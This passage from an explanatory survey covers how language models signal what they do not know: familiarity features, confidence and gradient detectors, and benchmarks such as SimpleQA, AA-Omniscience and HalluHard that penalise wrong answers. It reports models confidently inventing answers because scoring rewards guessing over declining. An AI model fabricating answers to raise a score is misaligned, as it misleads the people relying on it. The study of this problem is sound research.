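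The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it was trained as a chatbot, so post-training seems to have connected refusals to a familiarity signal that already existed. This is consistent with Brzezinka's experiment with well-known and unknown Polish names, in which adjusting one layer raised or lowered refusals.

The signal also affects recall. Some attention heads, components that copy information between tokens, carry facts about a name to the position where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature made them attend less even to names the model knew.

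However, recognizing a name doesn't show that a model can answer a particular question about it. Gemma could know two facts about a film and get four others wrong, and the film would still count as known. Ferrando and colleagues also searched a chat model's activations after the whole question for features that predict errors on the questions it attempted. The best one, in a small Gemma model, had an AUROC of 0.73 for films, cities and songs. In ordinary text, it activates on phrases about undisclosed facts, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". The feature could in principle reflect that the model lacks the particular fact asked for, but it could also reflect that the subject of the question is obscure.

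### Refusal as the default

Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, and introduced the research to general readers in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* explains that the model has a "default" circuit that makes it decline to answer. When a question falls within the model's knowledge, other features become active and suppress this circuit, and the model answers.

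On this account, a model can refuse without detecting a gap in its knowledge. It declines to answer a question about an invented person because nothing in the question has switched off its default refusal. A high refusal rate on invented names may then show only that the names are unfamiliar.

The account also explains a common kind of hallucination. A famous athlete's name can suppress the default refusal even if the question is about a minor early race whose result the model never learned. The model then makes up a plausible result. The questions about familiar athletes that Bielik could not answer would be examples of this.

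Anthropic's researchers traced individual prompts and presented cases in which their method gave clear results. The study therefore establishes that the mechanism exists, but not how often it misfires or how many hallucinations start this way.

A model can also recognise a name and still state a false fact about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that tests name features in English and Arabic, reports that in Arabic the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Changing the features affected this wrong answer too. The model recognised the tower normally but recalled its location wrongly.

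### Asking for a yes or no before the answer

Sampling ten answers is slow, and some systems need to decide before the model writes anything whether, for example, to search for documents or pass the question to a larger model. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) prompt the model to say "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer the question accurately. Instead of letting it reply, they apply the softmax to its raw scores for the two words to get the probability of "Yes", or P(Yes).

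The usual place to read these scores is the last token in the last layer, but the same calculation can be done at earlier tokens and layers, as if the network ended there. The paper's score, Internal Confidence, is a weighted average of all these values. A layer or token at distance d from the last one gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²). The last layer therefore gets about 72% of the weight, the one before it 27% and the one before that 1%. When layers and tokens are combined, the last two tokens in the last two layers get about 97% of the weight, so Internal Confidence stays close to the model's final output.

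Unlike P(IK), the method involves no training, so it can't overfit to a set of training questions. Chen and colleagues tested it on trivia (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ) and mathematics word problems (GSM8K). A question counted as known if the model's most likely answer was correct. The table gives AUROCs and includes predictive entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's token predictions are without asking the model about itself.

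| Model | Questions | Predictive entropy | P(Yes) | Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion | Trivia | 0.589 | 0.649 | 0.647 |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion | Science | 0.512 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion | Word problems | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.539 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Trivia | 0.585 | 0.554 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Science | 0.514 | 0.584 | 0.581 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Word problems | 0.661 | 0.526 | 0.657 |
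| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | Trivia | 0.593 | 0.678 | 0.719 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | Science | 0.532 | 0.600 | 0.626 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | Word problems | 0.664 | 0.550 | 0.668 |

The averaging helped the two larger models on trivia and word problems but made almost no difference to the smallest. On word problems, predictive entropy did as well or better. All of these scores are weak, and the best is 0.719.

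Internal Confidence's advantage is speed. On word problems with Qwen, it took 0.3 seconds per question. Semantic entropy took 152 seconds and scored only 0.600, perhaps because long chains of working are hard to group by meaning. The probability of the whole written answer scored slightly higher than Internal Confidence, at 0.685, but took 25 seconds.

On trivia, Chen and colleagues' method was less well calibrated than a plain average over layers and tokens. Its confidence was off by about 25 points for Llama and 27 for Qwen, compared with 13 and 4 for the average. These results contradict their claim that the method is consistently better calibrated than the alternatives.

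The yes-or-no question may also be unreliable. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a given name, the model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Adding their features changed this only slightly. A model's refusals and its answers to questions about its own knowledge may therefore depend on partly different signals.

### Reading the gradient

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, start from a weakness of detectors that read activations directly. They had a model answer questions with and without retrieved documents, and plotted its last-layer activations. The points separated clearly by whether the prompt included documents, but not by whether the answer was correct. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found that P(IK) rose when they put a relevant article before a question. The *GRADE* result raises the possibility that some of that rise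 came from the mere presence of an article, though Kadavath and colleagues' experiments with wrong and irrelevant hints make it unlikely that this was the whole effect.

GRADE instead uses gradients, which show how each weight in a network would have to change to reduce a measure of error called a loss. One version runs before the model answers and uses the entropy of the model's next-token prediction as the loss. The other runs afterwards and uses the improbability of the model's answer.

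In each layer, GRADE measures in how many independent directions the gradient points. The count, called the stable rank, gives less weight to faint directions. In the version that runs before the answer it is

stable rank = sum of the strengths of all directions / strength of the strongest

Four directions with strengths 4, 2, 1 and 1 have a stable rank of 2, and four equally strong ones have a stable rank of 4. Wang and colleagues divide the gradient's stable rank by that of the layer's activations:

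rank ratio = stable rank of gradient / stable rank of activations

Longer prompts raise both numbers, so dividing one by the other removes much of the effect of length. On questions that a Llama model got wrong even when given documents, prompt length correlated at 0.59 with the rank of the activations but only 0.18 with the ratio. A small classifier then learns from labelled questions which pattern of ratios across the layers is associated with correct answers.

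These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The activation probe, called Align-P, also learns from labelled questions and reads the activations before the model answers. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several documents, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Questions | Internal Confidence | Activation probe | GRADE, before answer | GRADE, after answer |
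|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google queries | 0.669 | 0.793 | 0.888 | 0.841 |
| TriviaQA | 0.715 | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.774 |
| HotpotQA | 0.651 | 0.806 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| MMLU | 0.651 | 0.506 | 0.751 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | 0.639 | 0.766 | 0.767 | 0.893 |
| MATH | 0.627 | 0.607 | 0.841 | 0.962 |

The comparison with Internal Confidence favours GRADE, which learned from labelled questions of the same kind, while Internal Confidence had no training. Comparing GRADE with the activation probe is fairer. Before the model answered, GRADE clearly outperformed the probe on four of the six sets and matched it on the other two.

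The results are more mixed on unfamiliar questions. Wang and colleagues trained both detectors on HotpotQA prompts without documents and tested them on prompts with documents. GRADE scored 0.842 and the activation probe scored 0.673. In the same test on TriviaQA, the probe scored slightly higher, with 0.817 to GRADE's 0.809. When they trained on one collection of questions and tested on another, the version that runs after the answer transferred best. The version that runs before it lost a lot of accuracy, even between Google queries and trivia, which are both simple factual questions. A user who wants a warning before any text appears would have to collect new labelled questions for each use.

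Wang and colleagues interpret the gradient as an estimate of the knowledge a question requires but the model lacks. This interpretation seems too strong, because neither loss includes the correct answer. If a model gives high probability to a false answer, the loss is as small as for a true one. They also report that the ratios for answerable and unanswerable questions overlap in size and differ only in their pattern across layers. The classifier has learned a pattern that correlates with errors in these collections, but the theory doesn't identify which errors.

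### Recall or truth

A detector can score well by detecting only whether a model is recalling something about the subject. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mostly reflect this kind of recall. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*.

Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in the training text. This association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which they count as correct, but it can also lead the model to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" the same way, which is false. If both answers come from the same association, the activations behind them should look alike. A made-up birthplace for someone the model has never encountered comes from a different process, so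 its activations should look different.

To test this, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its prediction changed. They called the error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination if it was not. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

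They then trained detectors separately on each kind of error. These are the AUROCs for telling Llama's errors from its correct answers:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
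| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The detector in the page views row used only the person's popularity and no information from the model, yet it caught unassociated errors nearly as well as the best internal signal. Much of what the probes detect in these errors may simply be that the person is obscure.

Training a model to refuse had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so for familiar subjects the training did not teach it which answers were wrong. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that led to such errors only to 33%. In a late layer,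 the activations behind unassociated errors resembled one another, which may have given the model a common pattern to learn, while those behind associated errors were as scattered as those behind correct answers.

The errors that go undetected are also concentrated among the subjects people are likely to ask about. Cheang and colleagues split the subjects into three groups by page views. In the most popular group, 52% of Llama's answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Associated errors therefore made up 29% of all errors about this group, compared with about 1% of errors about the least popular group.

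### How far the objection reaches

Part of this result comes from how Cheang and colleagues selected the errors. An associated error had to depend on the name more strongly than the average correct answer does, so they chose the wrong answers that most resembled correct ones on an internal measure. Detectors based on attention to the name were therefore bound to perform poorly. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this about attention and point out that the other signals failed too. But those signals come from the same process of recall, so they are not fully independent evidence.

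The best probe also scored 0.69 on associated errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.72. That is too weak to rely on but clearly above chance, so the activations contain some information about correctness beyond familiarity. And an associated error doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact. Each fact had only one prompt, and a model that gives the wrong father in one wording might give the right one in another. Under the definition that requires only one successful wording, such a fact is inside the knowledge boundary, and the error is a failure to retrieve it.

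The findings are encouraging for out-of-distribution detection in the narrow sense, because such a detector should signal when the model has nothing to recall about a subject. The objection applies when people use the same signal to decide whether an answer about a familiar subject is true.

Semantic entropy also has this problem. The agreement test in the table is a closely related method, and its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.62 on associated errors, which fits Farquhar and colleagues' warning about consistent mistakes. The features for known names have the problem too, since they measure familiarity by design. Anthropic's account of the misfiring default describes much the same failure inside the model.

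Internal Confidence and GRADE might do better, because both take in the whole question and not just the name. Their published scores can't settle it. AUROC is an average over pairs, so a detector's score on a mixture of errors is the average of its scores on each kind, weighted by their shares. Suppose a detector scores 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, and the errors occur in the proportions that Cheang and colleagues found for Llama. Its overall score would be

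0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89

which is what GRADE scored on Google queries before the answer. GRADE may be much better than this on associated errors, or no better at all. Wang and colleagues report results by collection, not by type of error.

A more direct test would use people about whom a model gets some facts right and others wrong, and check whether a detector ranks the right answers above the wrong ones for each person. Page views and name features would score exactly 0.5, because they give every question about a person the same value. A higher score could only come from the particular fact, or from some types of fact being harder in general, such as a mother's name compared with a spouse's. Comparing the same type of fact across equally famous people would help separate those two explanations.

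## 2024 to 2026: benchmarks that score a wrong answer below a refusal

A model can have an internal signal that it lacks a fact and still guess, because post-training shapes what it does with the signal. Developers judge that training partly by test scores. If a test gives zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", developers can't raise the score by teaching the model to decline. Several benchmarks published since 2024 try to remove the incentive to guess.

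### SimpleQA and its three grades

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, in a paper by Wei and colleagues called *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. The benchmark has 4,326 short questions on subjects such as science, geography, history and popular culture. According to Pan and colleagues, each question has a single indisputable answer that two people verified independently. A grading model marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so wrong answers and refusals are no longer counted together.

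The summary score still treats them more alike than it seems to. SimpleQA combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted, this F-score is

F = 2c / (1 + a)

Attempting one more question, with probability p of being right, adds p to the expected number of correct answers and 1 to the number of attempts. The score therefore rises on average whenever p is greater than half the model's current score, F. GPT-4.1 scored 0.35 in Pan and colleagues' tests, so it would have raised its expected score by giving any answer with more than about an 18% chance of being right. The threshold gets near 50% only for a model with an almost perfect score.

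### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used this observation about scoring to explain more generally why chatbots make things up. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time. These are confabulations in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, since the answer changes from one run to the next.

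Their explanation has two parts, and the one about pretraining is a mathematical proof. Take a classifier that has to say whether a statement is valid, and test it on an even mixture of valid statements and random errors. Any base model can serve as such a classifier if one accepts the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

share of errors the model generates ≥ 2 × share of statements it misclassifies − two correction terms

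One correction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. It is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The other correction measures miscalibration and should be small after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier can do no better than chance for people whose birthday never appears in the training text. It misclassifies half the statements about them, and the bound implies that nearly all the birthdays the model generates for these people are wrong.

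The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of them. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would fall below this rate, but it would imitate its training text very poorly.

Post-training could teach a model to decline in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to, because of how tests are graded. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p and a refusal scores 0, so guessing is the better choice even when p is 1%.

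Now let a wrong answer cost k points. The expected score of an answer becomes

p − (1 − p) × k

To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence t, set k = t / (1 − t). The condition for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0

p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t

p > t

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. The paper mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of 67%. For a model with 60% confidence in an answer, the expected score for giving it is 0.2 points when the penalty is 1 and −0.6 points when the penalty is 3.

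Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which a refusal may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that more hallucination tests won't help, because the scores developers care about would still reward guessing. It proposes that mainstream benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state in every question how confident a model should be before it answers. When the penalty is unstated, a bold model does better under some values and a cautious one under others. Stating the confidence threshold lets a single model do best at every threshold, by declining more often as the threshold rises. Researchers could check for this by running the same questions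 at several thresholds.

The algebra is certain, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in real chatbots comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under each scoring scheme and compare the results, although others have since rewarded abstention in training. Developers also faced much the same public benchmarks in 2025 but released models that differed widely in how often they guessed.

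### 6,000 questions with a penalty

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured those habits in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks which Privy Council case of 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law.

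An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. It revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on details about the source itself, such as the date the Python 3.13 documentation was last edited. Fewer than 2% of the questions concern information first published in 2025, so the benchmark mainly tests obscure facts rather than events after the training cutoff.

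To make sure the questions were hard enough, the system also tried them on models from many developers. This may favour questions that the models of 2025 got confidently wrong, so the benchmark's error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

Models answer without any tools or documents. The prompt asks for just the answer, and instructs a model that doesn't know, or that needs more context, to be clear about this because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Gemini 2.5 Flash then gives each response one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton, the grades work like this:

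| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| "I'm not certain of the exact value…" | Not attempted |

The grading instructions count hedged guesses as not attempted, including a sample response that disclaims knowledge of who proposed a famous thought experiment but names two candidates, one of them right. The instructions are strict about some details, however, and mark "1.5" as incorrect if the right software version is 1.5.0.

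The main score is the Omniscience Index:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many right as wrong answers scores 0. Partial answers and refusals neither add nor subtract points. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which leaves out the questions a model got right:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

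The index subtracts as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so by Kalai and colleagues' rule a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The prompt doesn't state this threshold. A model that is 60% sure of a date could reasonably decide that it doesn't know it, and by following the instruction it would give up an expected 0.2 points. The index therefore partly measures how a model interprets "know", the problem Kalai and colleagues wanted to avoid by stating the threshold.

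### The launch results

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The table shows four of the models, and all figures except the scores are percentages. The shares of wrong answers and the scores for other penalties are calculated from published figures that Artificial Analysis rounded, so they may be off by about a point, or by a few points when the penalty is 3.

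| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused or partial | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty 0.5 | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48 | 20 | 5 | −58 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64 | 19 | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26 | 5 | −6 | −50 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | 14 | −10 | −109 |

GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, but it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, and its index was negative. Claude 4.5 Haiku was much less accurate, and its index was also negative even though it had the lowest hallucination rate.

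The ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. GPT-5 beats Haiku if the penalty is half a point, and Haiku beats all the others here if it is three points. The last column shows how the answers the models gave would have scored under the higher penalty, but a model told about that penalty might have declined more often.

A program that refused every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a future version could lower the penalty to half a point. They also note that no real model came close to doing this, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. But a model can also raise its score by refusing only some questions at random. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong, for an index of −20 and a hallucination rate of 100%. If it instead declined half of them at random, it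 would get about 20 right and 30 wrong. Its index would rise to −10 and its hallucination rate would fall to 37.5%, even though it was no better at recognising what it didn't know.

The hallucination rate is the more misleading of the two figures when models differ in caution. For the two invented models compared earlier, the rate would be 2% for the overcautious B and 17% for the more discerning A. The index at least puts A ahead, by 30 to 8, because B earns no points for the right answers it withholds.

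Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), emphasizes that models that know more are not necessarily better at declining to answer when they don't know. Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The ranking also changed with the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

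### From 5 points to 67

Google's new model, Gemini 3 Pro, soon took the lead through higher accuracy. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a score of 13 and accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. That works out at about 53% right and 40% wrong, so the model rarely declined to answer, and it gave a wrong answer to roughly 85% of the questions it didn't get right.

By spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with a score of 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but scored only 20 because the benchmark subtracts the percentage of wrong answers, which was 37%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was about 86%.

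In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, removing questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. Most models' scores fell as a result. The definitions stayed the same, though the index is now called the net score. If a model had answered all the removed questions correctly, its accuracy and net score would fall but its hallucination rate wouldn't change, because that rate excludes correct answers.

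Some of the questions are public (a sample of 600 in the original benchmark), so developers could train on them. When version 1.1 launched, the scores of 86 models on its public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. This is good evidence that training on the public questions has not inflated the results.

In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had Claude Fable 5.2 in first place, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. A little arithmetic gives its share of wrong answers:

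wrong answers = 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions

not answered correctly = 100 − 79 = 21%

hallucination rate ≈ 12 / 21 = 57%

The two published numbers are rounded, so the model with the best score could have given a wrong answer to anywhere from 51% to 63% of the questions it did not get right. That rate was higher than the 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus a year earlier. The share of all questions answered wrongly still fell from 31% to 12%, on a version without the easiest questions, mainly because the newer model answered far more questions correctly.

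Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a rate of 57%. Suppose it is 87% sure of its answer to each of 91 questions and has no idea about another nine. With a penalty of 1, it should answer the 91 and decline the nine. It would get about 79 right and 12 wrong, the same result as Claude Fable 5.2. No rule for declining could remove the 12 errors without also losing right answers, because the model has no way to tell them apart. We can't tell from the leaderboard figures whether Fable resembles this model or one that could have spotted many of its errors.

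Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Their accuracy must have been well below Fable's. The three highest net scores were 67, 65 and 64, all for settings of Claude Fable 5.2, so neither Gemini model can have scored above 64. Rearranging the two definitions, with every quantity as a fraction, gives

accuracy = (net score + hallucination rate) / (1 + hallucination rate)

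and therefore at most (0.64 + 0.04) / 1.04, or about 66% after allowing for rounding. The Gemini models must have declined, or only partly answered, about a third of the questions or more. But they gave wrong answers to no more than about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable's share.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a Gemini model's accuracy were 60%, for example, it would overtake Fable once the penalty reached about 1.8 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 65%. A lawyer checking a citation might well want a higher threshold.

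LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%. So a model can get a low rate without knowing much, and a low rate doesn't show that it declined the right questions.

AA-Omniscience follows some of the advice of Kalai and colleagues, who wanted penalties for wrong answers in the scores that developers compete on. It is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A developer who teaches a model to guess now loses points in that ranking, but only on this test.

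### Recognising ignorance and refusing often

Pan and colleagues published the Refusal Index in October 2025. It is the correlation between a model's refusals and its errors. To calculate it, they run the model twice and forbid refusal in the second run. They can then sort each question into one of four groups, based on whether the model refused it in the first run and whether its answer, voluntary or forced, was wrong.

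They estimate the correlation from the sizes of these groups. The method assumes that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to decline it and one for its tendency to get it wrong, and that both follow a bell curve. The model declines when the former passes a cutoff and errs when the latter passes another. The overall refusal and error rates fix the cutoffs. A computer then finds the correlation ρ between the hidden scores that makes the four counts most likely, and a formula converts it to a rank correlation:

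Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 wrong if it answered them all. If it declined at random, about 25 questions would be both declined and ones it would get wrong, and the index would be 0. An overlap of 30 questions gives an index of about 0.30, and an overlap of 40 gives 0.80.

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on SimpleQA. The table shows six of them and adds the net score each would have had under AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1.

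| Model | Right | Declined | F-score | Net score | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 0.15 | 3 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 0.05 | −3 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 50% | 0.21 | −18 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 0.45 | 12 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 0.35 | −26 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 41% | 0.10 | −43 | 0.12 |

None of the 16 models scored above 0.52 on the Refusal Index, which measures how closely a model's refusals track its errors. Qwen3-235B had the best F-score and the best net score, but a lower Refusal Index than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku attempted only 7% of the questions, so few people would choose it to answer questions like these. The index is designed not to depend on how much a model knows or how often it declines, so it can't show by itself which model is more useful.

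Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index, and model size had no strong relationship with it. The best predictor was the model's developer. The two Claude models scored highest, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models all scored lower than their accuracy would suggest. Most developers had only two or three models in the comparison, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits the differences between developers in AA-Omniscience.

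A fair measure of how well a model recognizes questions it can't answer should not change when a prompt only makes the model more cautious. Pan and colleagues tested five models with four prompts, which ranged from telling the model to make reasonable guesses to telling it to prefer "unanswered" over any risk of error. Across the prompts, the index's standard deviation was at most 9% of its mean for four of the models and 23% for the fifth, a small Gemma model. Averaged over all five models, this ratio was 9% for the index, 22% for the F-score and 39% for the refusal rate.

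The nearly constant ρ across several refusal rates for the same model is also the best support for the bell-curve assumption. A single table of four counts can't test the assumption, because once the refusal and error rates are fixed, only one count is free to vary, and some value of ρ will always match it. Pan and colleagues compared the bell curve with three other mathematical shapes and found that it fitted best on average.

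They also checked the Refusal Index, which needs at most two answers per question, against a more direct method. They asked each question 100 times, recorded how often the model declined, and calculated how well that frequency separated right answers from wrong ones, measured as AUROC. Across models, the AUROC had a correlation of 0.85 with the Refusal Index.

The claim that the Refusal Index ranks models consistently is weaker. Pan and colleagues compared rankings across eight test settings, using a measure of agreement that is 1 when all the rankings are the same and about 0.25 when they are random. The index scored 0.47 and the F-score 0.90. After they controlled for both accuracy and refusal rate, the index scored higher, at 0.49 against 0.39. The index picks up something that the older measures miss, but its rankings still change a good deal from one setting to another. Pan and colleagues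 describe the signal as relatively weak and recommend somewhat larger sets of questions.

Models also became worse at choosing what to decline when given misleading material. In one test, Pan and colleagues mixed ordinary factual questions with questions whose accompanying documents contradicted one another. The average index for five models was 0.24, half their score on the factual questions alone.

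### Longer conversations

All these benchmarks use short questions with short answers. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, point out that such questions become easy once a model can search the web. GPT-5 with web search got 95.1% of SimpleQA right, and an estimated 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, which leaves little room for improvement. HalluHard instead tests detailed answers in conversations.

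The benchmark starts from 950 questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each answer, another language model writes a follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. The model being tested has to cite a source for its factual claims.

For the three subjects with citations, an automated judge picks up to five claims from each answer, searches for the cited source and reads it, including PDF files. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For example, one response included the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper is real, but it requires answers that don't change over time. For programming, the judge checks for invented packages, functions and arguments, and counts the whole response as a hallucination if it finds even one.

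hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims checked

This formula doesn't count refusals. A model that declines to discuss a case makes no claim for the judge to check, so its score doesn't change. In AA-Omniscience, however, a refusal lowers the hallucination rate, so the percentages from the two benchmarks are not comparable.

These are the rates for two models that were among the best in early 2026, with and without web search:

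| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Most of the failures are in the content attributed to a source. On research questions without web search, the judge rejected 39% of Claude Opus 4.5's references and found that 84% of its claims were not supported by the cited source. With search, these figures fell to 7% and 30%. Fan and colleagues suggest that paper titles appear all over the web, while the details often appear only in the papers themselves.

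An unsupported claim may still be true, since the model could have learned the fact elsewhere and cited the wrong paper. The benchmark tests whether a model can remember what a particular document contains, which is harder than knowing the fact. On about 120 claims from ten research answers, the judge agreed with human annotators about the content of the source 88% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time. The judge's agreement is high enough to trust only the large differences in the table.

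Hallucinations became more common in later turns of the conversations with citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, and Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes. In programming, the hallucination rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

These conversations can't show whether a model invents details or has difficulty giving precise answers, so Fan and colleagues added an experiment with 350 short questions. For art and research, they used the same templates to ask about fabricated items, such as paintings and papers that don't exist, and real but obscure ones, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to decline questions about the fabricated items and more likely to hallucinate about the obscure ones.

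One proposed explanation is that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one often has some. That slight familiarity may lead a model to attempt an answer without having enough information to get it right. Anthropic described a similar failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which recognising a name suppresses the model's default refusal even though the fact is missing. If the pattern holds generally, a test that uses only invented things will overstate how well a model detects gaps in its knowledge of real ones.

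In this experiment, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more when it reasoned before answering, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

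## 2025 to 2026: how reasoning training and abstention training change refusals

Fan and colleagues switched reasoning on in a finished model, GPT-5.2, whereas *AbstentionBench* measures the effect of training a model to reason. Researchers at Meta assembled the benchmark in 2025 from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions mixed with answerable ones.

### Reasoning models on unanswerable questions

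The benchmark covers six reasons for not giving a definite answer:

| Kind of question | Why a model should hold back |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail would not help |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue |
| Stale | The answer has changed since the model's training |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views or experience |
| Missing context | The accompanying text lacks a necessary detail |
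| Unclear intent | The question itself could mean several things |

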